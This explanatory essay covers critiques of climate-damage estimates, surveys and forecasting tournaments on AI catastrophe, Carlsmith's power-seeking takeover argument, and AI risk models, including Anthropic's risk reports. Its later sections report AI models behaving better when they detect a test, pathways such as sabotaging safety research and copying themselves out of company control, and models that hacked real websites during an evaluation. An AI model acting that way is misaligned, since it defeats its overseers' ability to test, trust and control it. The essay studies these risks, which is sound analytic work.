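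The usual method of fitting a line makes this possible because it minimises squared errors, so a miss of 90 points counts as much as 324 misses of 5 points. The regions of a country also tend to have warm years together, so their errors push the result in the same direction. In the Potsdam model, the false collapse could match temperature changes from any of several earlier years, and the calculation added up those effects.

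Before publication, an anonymous reviewer found the paper "fairly convincing" but the results "unintuitively large", and approved it after an exchange with the authors. The reviewer was right to be suspicious, but only recalculating the result without Uzbekistan revealed the problem.

### Regions that rise and fall together

The second critique concerned uncertainty. The Potsdam team divided countries into regions, about 20 each on average, which gave it roughly ten times as many observations as national data would have. But regions of one country share a currency, a government and a business cycle. In *Spatial correlation in economic analysis of climate change*, Schötz (2025) found an average correlation of 0.65 between regions of the same country in the growth that the model did not explain.

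If 20 regions also share their weather, a correlation of 0.65 between them leaves them with about as much information as 1.5 independent regions, since 20/(1 + 19 × 0.65) is about 1.5. The team allowed for correlation between years in the same region, which turned out to be close to zero, but not for correlation between regions, so its uncertainty ranges were much too narrow.

When Schötz allowed for correlation within countries, average temperature no longer had a statistically significant effect on growth. Warming may still be harmful, but its effect could not be distinguished from chance in these data. Projected losses under high and low emissions also became indistinguishable until at least 2100. Under the paper's definition, losses for the rest of the century would then count as committed merely because the estimate had become less certain, which suggests that the definition was poor.

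### The correction and the retraction

Kotz and colleagues accepted most of the criticism and published a revised analysis. They corrected the Uzbek data, dropped growth figures that spanned a change of source, added a control for curved economic trends and allowed for correlation between regions up to 500 km apart. The estimated loss by mid-century fell only from 19% to 17%, but the likely range widened from 11–29% to 6–31%. According to PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025), the estimated cost fell proportionally more, from $38 trillion to $32 trillion, because more of the loss now fell on poorer regions.

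Solomon Hsiang, one of the first group of critics, said in the Daily Herald's report that researchers should not alter a method to get the result they hope for, and called the approach "antithetical to the scientific method". PIK replied that each change addressed a point the critics had raised, and that removing Uzbekistan now gave a result within the main range.

Correcting a country's data is better than discarding it, so the 6% figure was never a proper replacement for 19%. But the data correction alone does not explain the 17%. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., a frequent critic of climate economics, reports in *Too Big to Fail* (2025) that correcting the Uzbek figures in the original model reduced the estimated losses for 2100 by about two thirds. The new controls therefore probably brought the mid-century estimate back up. They may well be an improvement, but an estimate that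 moves between 6% and 17% with defensible changes is less certain than its authors first believed.

Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025) that the correction had not resolved his objection either, because regions in the same economic zone move together even when they are far apart. PIK (2025) defended the 500 km limit to the same outlet, saying that correlations weaken with distance and that the revised analysis also gave results without a limit. Schötz's figures support his objection, since regions of one country had a correlation of 0.66 when they were more than 1,000 km apart and 0.65 when they were closer. *Rethinking Climate Econometrics* (2025) found a similar pattern between countries, with distant EU members more closely correlated than countries elsewhere that were closer together.

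Even the authors' revised range is wide. If the errors roughly follow a bell curve, a likely range of 6 to 31% implies a 90% range from a gain of about 2% to a loss of about 41%.

*Nature* judged the changes too large for a correction, and the authors retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) announced that the authors would submit a revised version for peer review. The revision was still pending when the EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken* discussed it in 2026, and no reviewed version seems to have appeared since.

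### Who had used the figure

By the time of the retraction, other papers had cited the Potsdam study 168 times, and it had been the second most mentioned climate paper in the media in 2024. Its most important user was the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and financial supervisors. The NGFS publishes scenarios that its members use to test whether banks could survive climate-related losses. The EDHEC Climate Institute confirms that the network based its latest damage estimates on the study, and that these were more pessimistic than the previous ones.

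In *Cargo Cult Climate Economics*, Pielke (2026) dates those scenarios to November 2024 and counts more than 130 central banks that had adopted the NGFS framework, including the Bank of England and the European Central Bank. A bank could therefore use the 19% estimate without citing the paper, though not every bank that adopted the framework necessarily relied on it. AFP reports that *Nature* added an editor's note about the paper's data and methods, also in November 2024, over a year before the retraction.

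The US Congressional Budget Office also used the study. The Daily Signal's *Turns Out Major Climate Study Peddled by Media Relied on Bunk Data* mentions a report from December 2024, and Pielke lists an analysis from February 2025 in which the Potsdam paper raised the office's range of damages. The Daily Herald lists the World Bank as another user. These users could not undo the paper's effect by deleting a citation, because they had used its numbers in their own calculations.

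Some accounts also confuse the Uzbek error with a separate one made in printing. Pielke blames the Uzbek error on a mix-up between decimals and percentage points, but Retraction Watch reports that *Nature* had corrected a printing mistake of that kind in July 2024.

### The dispute over heat losses

A second set of estimates from regional growth data has had similar problems. *Globally unequal effect of extreme heat on economic growth* (Callahan and Mankin, 2022) estimated that heat waves made worse by humans cost the world between $5 trillion and $29 trillion from 1992 to 2013, and that poor tropical regions were harmed most. In 2025, Callahan and Mankin used the method to attribute $28 trillion in losses to 111 fossil fuel companies, and wrote that "the scientific case for climate liability is closed".

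In 2026, the statisticians Abraham Wyner and Ryan Brill published a reanalysis of the 2022 *Science Advances* paper. Pielke (2026) built on their work in *A $28 Trillion Mistake* and recalculated the results of both papers with the original data and code. He found that the $28 trillion estimate becomes $43 trillion with temperature in Fahrenheit and $359 trillion with temperature in kelvins.

Real losses cannot depend on whether temperature is measured in Celsius or kelvins. According to Pielke, the problem arises because the model multiplies the temperature of hot spells by a region's average temperature. If the average rises by one degree in a place where hot spells reach 35°C, the product rises by 35 in Celsius but by 308 in kelvins. The full statistical model contains a separate term for average temperature that offsets this difference, but the calculation of losses omitted that term.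 Fixing this alone reduced the total to about $3 trillion.

Pielke found another break in the data like Uzbekistan's, this time in Honduras, where output in 14 regions appeared to jump by 76% to 395% when the data source changed in 2001. Removing those 14 figures, out of more than 20,000, cut the original total by a third. Measuring growth in local currency after inflation, so that a currency crash no longer looked like a collapse in production, cut the original total by half. A fourth correction, to the timing of delayed effects, raised the total to $39 trillion. With all four corrections, the results ranged from a loss of $2 trillion to a gain of $5 trillion.

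The objection about temperature scales is the strongest, because anyone with the code can check it without taking a view on climate policy. The other corrections involve more judgement. Pielke has argued against this kind of research for years and wants both papers retracted. He invited Callahan and Mankin to respond and offered to publish their answer. Even if he is right about every error, a total near zero would show only that this method cannot measure the losses, since heat may still have done serious harm.

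### What current estimates agree on

Kotz and colleagues defended their work by listing three conclusions they considered consistent with the wider literature: climate change substantially reduces economic output, the losses exceed the cost of ambitious emissions cuts, and the countries that lose most are already the poorest and have contributed least to the problem. The evidence is better for the first and third conclusions than for the second, which also depends on the discount rate and on how much of the loss those cuts would prevent.

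Researchers agree much less about the size of the losses. A well-known 2015 paper by Burke, Hsiang and Miguel estimated that unmitigated warming would reduce GDP per person by 23% by 2100. The Potsdam study gives the same figure when Uzbekistan is excluded, but this is weak confirmation because both studies infer climate damage from past growth. HeraldNet's *Retraction of climate study doesn’t improve outlook much* cites a newer estimate of 40% by 2100 under high emissions. Another recent paper by Bilal and Känzig found that one degree of warming reduces world GDP by more than 20%.

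Some of the spread comes from different assumptions about population, growth and warming. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (Kopits, Kraynak and colleagues, 2025) applied the same assumptions to several American studies and obtained a narrower and lower range of losses for 2100. *Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages*, by Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner, found that allowing for different amounts of warming in each season increases estimated mid-century damage by about 16%. EDHEC Climate Institute used different data from the Potsdam paper and obtained losses of the same order of magnitude. It also pointed out that most such studies leave out tipping points, abrupt changes in the climate that could make the damage much worse.

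The most general criticism comes from Finbar Curtin and Matt Burgess of the University of Wyoming, whose 2026 preprint Pielke describes. They retested three influential studies, including the one by Burke and colleagues. Removing six unusual observations from that study, such as Iraq's recovery after 2003, weakened the effect by more than a fifth, and in data from after 2000 the effect disappeared. Curtin and Burgess concluded that this method cannot reliably measure the size of the damage. They did not conclude that the damage is zero, and their argument does not support low estimates either. Researchers cannot check damage estimates against measurements, as they can with temperature projections, because nobody can observe how large the economy would have been without warming.

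## Probabilities of AI catastrophe from surveys, tournaments and chains of argument

AI has never caused a catastrophe on the scale that people fear, so forecasters have no past rate to project. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, points out that a trend fitted to the few deaths AI has caused would probably imply a very low chance of extinction. But that trend would describe current systems, and the fear is about future ones. Nuclear engineers also lacked accidents to count, but they could test pumps and valves, whereas estimates of AI catastrophe rest mostly on judgement. Researchers gather these judgements in surveys and forecasting tournaments, or break an argument for catastrophe into steps and give each step a probability.

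Individual experts disagree widely about the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance at 99%, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, who considers it effectively zero.

### What AI researchers answered

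AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the best-known survey in October 2023. It invited everyone it could reach who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022, and offered them $50 to take part. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

One question was about the long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, including the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction. Respondents also got one of three more direct questions, chosen at random. The basic version was about the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity.

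| Question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, because humans cannot control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

A journalist could therefore accurately report the researchers' estimate as 5%, 10%, 16% or 19%. The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. If ten researchers answered 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 75%, their median would be 5% and their mean 16.4%, close to the real results for the basic question. The two highest answers account for 70% of that mean, but raising both to 99% would leave the median at 5%.

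The wording made a smaller difference, but an illogical one. The median estimate for extinction caused by losing control of AI was twice the median for extinction from AI in general, as it had been in AI Impacts' 2022 survey. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. Naming a particular route to disaster may make the disaster easier to imagine.

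Answers about timing depended even more on the wording. Respondents gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but at every occupation only by 2116. The date for tasks had moved 13 years closer since 2022, while the medians for extinction had not changed. Many respondents may have picked a round number to express some worry, rather than deriving it from their expectations about AI progress.

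### Who took part and how they understood the question

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions were asked from the perspective of people who already believed in existential risk. If many unworried researchers also declined, the survey results would overstate the risk.

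AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives good reasons to think that self-selection among respondents had little effect on the median. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. Only about a tenth of respondents described the subject as a particular interest.

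The mean is more vulnerable, but probably not by much. If this interested tenth gave an average answer of 50% and were twice as likely as others to reply, correcting for that would lower the mean for the basic question from 16.2% to about 14%.

It is harder to know whether people mean the numbers they give. The journal version of the survey, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes an experiment in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Their answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked, and were much lower when the question included examples of very unlikely events. AI researchers have more practice with numbers, and those who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates. But some researchers could still have written 5% to mean "very unlikely".

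Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a similar question to the audience of an event at Harvard and got a mean of 50.5% before the discussion began. People who choose to attend such an event are likely to be worried about the subject. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put AI Impacts' question to 241 AI models. Their answers are not independent evidence, because the models learn from human writing, which probably includes coverage of these surveys.

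### Newer surveys with different thresholds

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments). In May and June 2026 it asked them about a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10% of the world's population, now over 800 million people, dies within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median answers for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work.

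| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The 10% figure is the most likely to make headlines, but it applies only if progress is rapid. It is also not directly comparable with AI Impacts' 5%, because the definitions differ. An AI takeover that killed nobody would count as disempowerment in the older survey but not as a catastrophe here. A disaster that killed a billion people but left the survivors in charge would count only here.

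Lower thresholds for catastrophe give much higher probabilities. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk and gave 18 of them a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least about 85% (1 − 0.9^18).

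The institute's panel was far less pessimistic about a similar event. Its experts gave a 62% chance that AI would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Together these figures imply a chance of about 15% by 2031, even though 50 deaths is a much lower threshold than a million. Overlap between the 18 risks could explain much of the gap, since one cyberattack might count under several of them. People who estimate many risks separately may also give probabilities that look modest individually but add up to an implausible total.

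Even professional forecasters can get the wording of a question wrong. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, which presented this panel, the Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its first report because it had treated the answers to one question as probabilities of an event, when the question had asked forecasters to predict what the panel would later think. A forecaster who is certain that progress will be moderate but expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid should answer 25% to such a question, despite giving rapid progress no chance.

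### The 2022 tournament

A survey gives people little reason to think hard. The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, was meant to give them more reason by rewarding accurate forecasts and arguments that improved other people's forecasts. It had 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and the rest mostly specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages. Participants worked alone, then in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of specialists, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's reasoning before settling on their answers.

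The superforecasters' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI experts' was 3%, about eight times as high. The 95% intervals were 0.10 to 0.75% and 0.49 to 10%. They show the uncertainty in each group's median, not the uncertainty about extinction. The experts' interval is wide because few of them took part and they disagreed.

The two groups' views converged very little after debate, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work on AI risk. Neither side could settle the argument by pointing to a result, because the questions that divided them concerned events decades away. Each group's outlook could also have persisted through four months of good arguments. Experts who work on AI risk may have chosen their field because they were already worried, and superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about the next year or two, where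 predicting no change is often correct.

### Did the more accurate forecasters worry less?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, on subjects such as renewable energy, nuclear weapons and AI benchmarks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall, so their accuracy did not give a reason to trust the superforecasters' lower estimates of extinction more. There was also no clear relationship between people's accuracy on these questions and their views on long-term risk.

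Both the superforecasters and the experts had expected slower AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off. Longterm Wiki reports that the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI advances that happened, compared with 24.6% from the experts. A low average alone would be weak evidence of poor forecasting, but the experts did better on the same questions.

The forecasters think faster AI progress is connected to a higher risk of extinction, although it does not necessarily make extinction more likely. The institute's 2026 figures allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, someone who gave rapid progress a 10% chance would put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 2.8% (0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10%). Raising the chance of rapid progress to 40% brings the risk to 5.2%. An error about the speed of AI can therefore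 nearly double the estimate, but it cannot explain an eightfold gap between two groups.

Both groups have since raised their expectations. In April and May 2026, they predicted when AI would outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. These dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Without that assumption, the experts' forecasts imply a 50% chance by around 2057.

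In 2022 the superforecasters had underestimated AI more than the experts had, but now they expected it to arrive slightly sooner. Even so, progress was already catching up with their new forecasts. Both groups predicted the length of the longest software tasks an AI model would complete with an 80% success rate by the end of 2026. Length was measured by how long a task takes a skilled person. The superforecasters' median was 3.5 hours and the experts' was 3.4. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

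### Carlsmith's six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, made public in 2021, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated how likely AI systems were to take power from humanity by 2070 because their goals differed from ours. He split the argument into six steps and gave each a probability that assumes all the earlier steps have come true.

| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
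| People can build AI that plans, understands its situation and outperforms humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making it merely attractive enough to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems seek power in harmful ways, causing over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
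| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The method resembles the reactor study's event trees, except that all six of Carlsmith's numbers are judgements. Critics can see which of them they dispute, which they couldn't do with a single guess. Someone who thinks AI will be easy to make safe can change the third step from 40% to 10%, which lowers the result to 1.3%.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate from 5% to more than 10%. Small changes to the probabilities of the steps are enough to double the original estimate. Changing the first five to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% gives 10.4%, though none of them moves by more than 12 points. Nobody can judge such probabilities to within 12 points, so the 5% estimate was uncertain by at least a factor of two even if every step was roughly right. It also covers only one route to disaster and only the years before 2070, so the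 total risk from AI would be higher.

### Whether long chains mislead

A common objection is that a long chain of steps makes almost any conclusion look improbable. If six steps each have a 90% chance, the conclusion has a 53% chance. A cautious analyst who lowers each step to 80% gets 26%, and one who chooses 70% gets 12%. Each adjustment looks small by itself, and people are often reluctant to call anything 95% certain.

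Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about AI risk, called this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example was a 2015 article in which the forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each, for an overall chance of about 2%. Trump won the nomination. The reasoning would have been weak even if Trump had lost, because a candidate who has cleared four hurdles is evidently stronger than expected and should have a better than even chance at the fifth.

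The same mistake is possible with Carlsmith's steps. The fifth assumes a world in which AI has already sought power and done a trillion dollars of damage. In that world, controlling AI has turned out to be hard, which makes a complete loss of control more likely than it seems today. But such damage would also alarm governments, which might then shut dangerous systems down. Taking the condition fully into account can therefore raise or lower the estimate.

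Chains of argument can also leave out other routes to catastrophe. A reactor analyst adds up the probabilities of many accident sequences, but a six-step argument describes only one sequence. Multiplying the probabilities of its steps correctly still gives too low a total if AI could also cause a catastrophe another way, such as through misuse by criminals or governments.

Sceptics object that people accept the premises too easily. A well-told story makes each step feel natural, and a reader who has no data may choose a number near the middle to avoid sounding overconfident. The survey result on loss of control supports this objection, since researchers gave a higher probability to the more specific disaster. The estimate also depends on how many steps the author chooses to list. Carlsmith's fifth step could be split into three: the systems avoid detection, gain enough resources and defeat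 every attempt to stop them. If a reader gave each a 60% chance, the probability of the whole step would fall from 40% to 22% and the final estimate from 5.1% to 2.8%.

Both objections describe real errors, but the errors push the estimate in opposite directions, so neither objection shows whether 5% is too high or too low. A useful check is to estimate the final outcome directly as well as through the steps. If the two estimates differ greatly, at least one of them should be rechecked.

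### Combining divided opinion

Averaging opinions is hard when people disagree about every step of an argument. In a three-step argument, for example, people who give each step a 10% chance get a final probability of 0.1%, while those who give each step a 90% chance get 72.9%.

| How to combine the two camps | Result |
|---|---|
| Average each step, then multiply | 12.5% |
| Average the final answers | 36.5% |
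| Take the geometric mean of the final odds | 4.9% |

Averaging the two camps' estimates gives 50% for each step, and 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 is 12.5%. Each camp probably has a general view, such as how hard it is to control something more capable than oneself, that shapes all its answers. Averaging step by step ignores this and treats the three disagreements as unrelated, as if the sceptics might be right about the first step and the worried camp about the other two. If one camp is entirely right, and each is equally likely to be the right one, the chance of catastrophe is 36.5%, almost three times as high.

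Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. In the comments on *Dissolving AI Risk*, its author wrote that there were fairly sound reasons to use the geometric mean of odds by default, but also a reasonable case for simple averages. The geometric mean keeps a few very high answers from dominating the average. For the ten researchers above, it gives about 8%, between their median of 5% and their mean of 16%.

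But the geometric mean gives great weight to answers near zero. If the sceptical camp's final answer were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the simple average would stay at about 36.5%, while the geometric mean would fall from 4.9% to 0.16%. This is a serious weakness if, as the experiment with college graduates suggests, people cannot reliably tell such small probabilities apart.

Simple averaging suits the case where one camp must be right, but the resulting 36.5% is a moderate view that nobody holds. Two groups that both answered 36.5% would produce the same average, yet they would have much less to learn from examining their disagreements.

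### Whether governments should use such numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that these estimates make speculation look like measurement. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire from past fires, and astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from the laws of physics. Extinction caused by AI has no past cases and no comparable theory, so estimates of its probability rest on personal judgement alone. They also argue that a government should not restrict people's freedom based on a number it cannot justify to those who disagree.

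They also doubt that a good record on ordinary questions is much evidence of skill at forecasting extremely rare events, and a calculation supports them. Even if extinction never happened, it would take about 110 separate centuries of observation for the evidence to favour the superforecasters' 0.38% over the AI experts' 3% by 20 to 1. Forecasters can therefore be badly wrong about extinction without their scores ever showing it.

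Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that probabilities make people accountable, because others can track who predicts AI progress accurately. She sees them as an addition to scenario planning and other tools. Her accountability argument is strong for forecasts of the next few years but weaker for extinction by 2100, since the tournament found no clear link between people's accuracy on near-term questions and their estimates of extinction risk.

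AI Impacts makes a more modest case. It argues that policy always depends on guesses about the future, and that a government that does nothing has implicitly guessed that the danger is small. Surveying thousands of researchers also disproved the common claim that nobody in the field was worried. It adds that its figures are rough and that the right response is often to study the problem urgently instead of acting on the exact number.

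The results of a policy model can depend heavily on the probability of catastrophe it assumes. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) compares AI companies racing each other with companies that follow a common rule. It assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, a figure from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, and finds that the common rule lowers the risk by 69 percentage points. With a starting figure of 25%, from another group of forecasters, the rule lowers the risk by only 21 points, and some of the alternatives in the model change rank. The paper usefully reports both results, but its main conclusions about the size of the effects depend on an input that nobody can measure. AI Impacts' medians of 5 to 10% are lower than both starting figures.

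News reports are even less helpful. The CBS News headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) gives a probability without a time frame or an explanation of how the researcher arrived at it.

The critics are right that a figure such as 5% cannot support a precise cost-benefit calculation, but that doesn't mean governments should treat the risk as zero, which would also be a guess. Many decisions don't need an exact figure. For example, 70% of respondents to the 2023 survey wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research, although their estimates of the risk of extinction ranged from negligible to very high. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.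 That precaution would be much more expensive than research, so the case for it depends more on the size of the risk.

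## AI risk models, company risk reports and their outside reviewers

Forecasters asked about human extinction by 2100 have to imagine for themselves how it would happen. Some researchers have asked instead about narrower dangers, such as an epidemic that people cause with help from AI, or criminals who use AI to extort money. Estimates of these dangers are easier to break into parts, some of which researchers can test within a few years. AI companies have also begun to assess the dangers of their own systems. In its regular risk reports, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rates the danger in words such as "low" and gives no probabilities.

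### AI and human-caused epidemics

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* explains that participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median specialist put the yearly risk at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% when the specialists assumed that LLMs had gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

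Over a decade, a yearly risk of 0.3% adds up to about 3%, and one of 1.5% to about 14%. The higher yearly risk means at least 1,200 more deaths a year on average, though most years would have none. The specialists expected that combining restrictions on AI models with mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders would undo most of the increase.

By 2025 leading models already outperformed expert virologists on the troubleshooting test, sooner than the panel had expected. That does not mean the yearly risk is now 1.5%. The condition covered several abilities, and passing one test meets only part of it. A forecaster who thought such models were years away had to imagine surprisingly fast AI progress, and may have raised the estimate because of other dangers in that scenario. A test score also measures how well a model answers questions, which may differ from how much it helps a person in a laboratory.

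A randomised trial by the organisation Active Site measured directly how access to LLMs affected people's laboratory skills. The institute asked forecasters to predict the results. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* reports that superforecasters predicted them more accurately than specialists in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk in 2028, and their answers moved closer together.

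The forecasters also thought the risk of an outbreak would double if a future trial found a fivefold improvement in skill. The earlier study had linked test scores and other abilities to a fivefold increase in risk. These answers are hard to reconcile, because a proven gain in laboratory skill should be more worrying than a high test score. The forecasters' starting estimates may already have included some help from AI by the time of the trial. But the step from a test score to a real danger is the least certain part of the 1.5% figure.

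### How to model AI-enabled cybercrime

Criminals attack computer systems every day, so a model of cybercrime can start from recorded cases. The research organisation SaferAI has published several papers on how to build one. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) has four main steps:

1. Choose a scenario, with a kind of attacker, a kind of target and a method of attack.
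2. Estimate the number of attackers, their attempts, their success rate and the damage in a world without AI.
3. Ask experts how these quantities would change if attackers had an AI model with a given score on hacking tests.
4. Combine the answers in a network of linked probabilities, and draw values from it at random many times to get a range of results.

To estimate success rates, the modellers divide an attack into stages taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics. The hacking tests are Cybench and BountyBench, two sets of tasks. In a Delphi process, the experts answer separately, see each other's answers and reasons, and then answer again. SaferAI also had LLMs play the part of the experts. This is much cheaper but, as with the AI models that answered AI Impacts' question, gives no independent check.

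An invented scenario shows how the numbers combine. Criminal groups break into the networks of small companies, lock their files and demand payment.

| Part of the scenario | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per group each year | 50 | 75 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 20% | 30% |
| Chance of then spreading through it | 40% | 40% |
| Chance of then locking the files | 25% | 25% |
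| Damage per successful attack | $200,000 | $220,000 |
| Total damage each year | $20 million | $59 million |

The total almost triples, although no single quantity rises by more than half. The least well supported number is the 30% chance of getting in. Companies and police may have records that support the 20%, but the increase to 30% is an expert's guess about what a test score means for real attacks. A guess of 25% would have made the total about $50 million, and 60% would have made it about $119 million. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) points out that no existing cybersecurity test connects its scores to concrete threats, such as whether a model could carry out a ransomware attack by itself.

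The experts' errors are probably correlated as well. If they overestimate how useful AI is to criminals, their figures for attackers, attempts, success and damage will all be too high. In the example, halving every increase lowers the total from $59 million to $36 million.

The "without AI" column will also become harder to fill in. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, cites Anthropic's account of what it called the first reported cyber espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. Crime figures from years when attackers used AI already include some of its effect, so a modeller who adds the experts' estimated increase to them counts part of that effect twice. Older figures avoid this problem but reflect out-of-date defences.

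Even so, these models are easier to check than estimates of extinction. If a model predicts that successful break-ins will rise by half within two years, insurers and police can look for the increase, although many victims never report an attack. If predictions about common attacks fail, that would also be a reason to distrust the same method when modellers apply it to rare and much larger attacks.

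### Probabilistic risk assessment without a list of parts

The cybercrime model works much like the event trees that engineers use for reactors. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data* cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's use of expert judgement as a precedent for AI. It argues that early AI risk models must rely heavily on such judgement because many of the dangers have never occurred, but that later models can rely on it less.

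The nuclear precedent is only partly reassuring. Nuclear experts estimate missing quantities for a plant whose pumps and pipes they can list, and a pump behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. An AI model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better as a result. Copies of one model also share its faults, so using one to check another may add as little safety as the third pump did in the reactor example.

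A more basic objection is that nobody can list in advance all the ways an AI system might fail. Anthropic's report of August 2026 covers eight pathways to catastrophe, including a model that sabotages safety research, one that copies itself out of the company's control and one that corrupts the training of its successors. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that the list is useful but does not accept that dealing with these eight pathways makes the total risk low. Anthropic prepared for the eight, so its success with them is poor evidence of how it would handle one it had not listed.

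A recent failure supports this objection because it involved a test accidentally left open to the internet, which is not among the eight pathways. According to thezvi, Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. The company discovered this only when it reviewed old records after similar trouble at OpenAI.

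An incomplete list of dangers can still help a company decide which to deal with first, as the reactor study did, but it gives only a minimum for the total risk.

### How Anthropic argued that the risk was low

Anthropic's series of risk reports began with a trial run in October 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". A model is misaligned if it acts in ways its developers would reject if they fully understood them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February gave much the same rating, but in August the company raised it to "low".

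Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) defines the risk as the total harm expected from misaligned behaviour despite safeguards. For each kind of misalignment, the expected harm is the probability that it occurs, multiplied by the harm it would cause and by the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. Anthropic put no numbers into the formula and supported it with verbal claims.

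| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's claim about the danger | Would safeguards prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Already known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, in a wide range of situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, only in particular situations | Expected harm is low | Likely |

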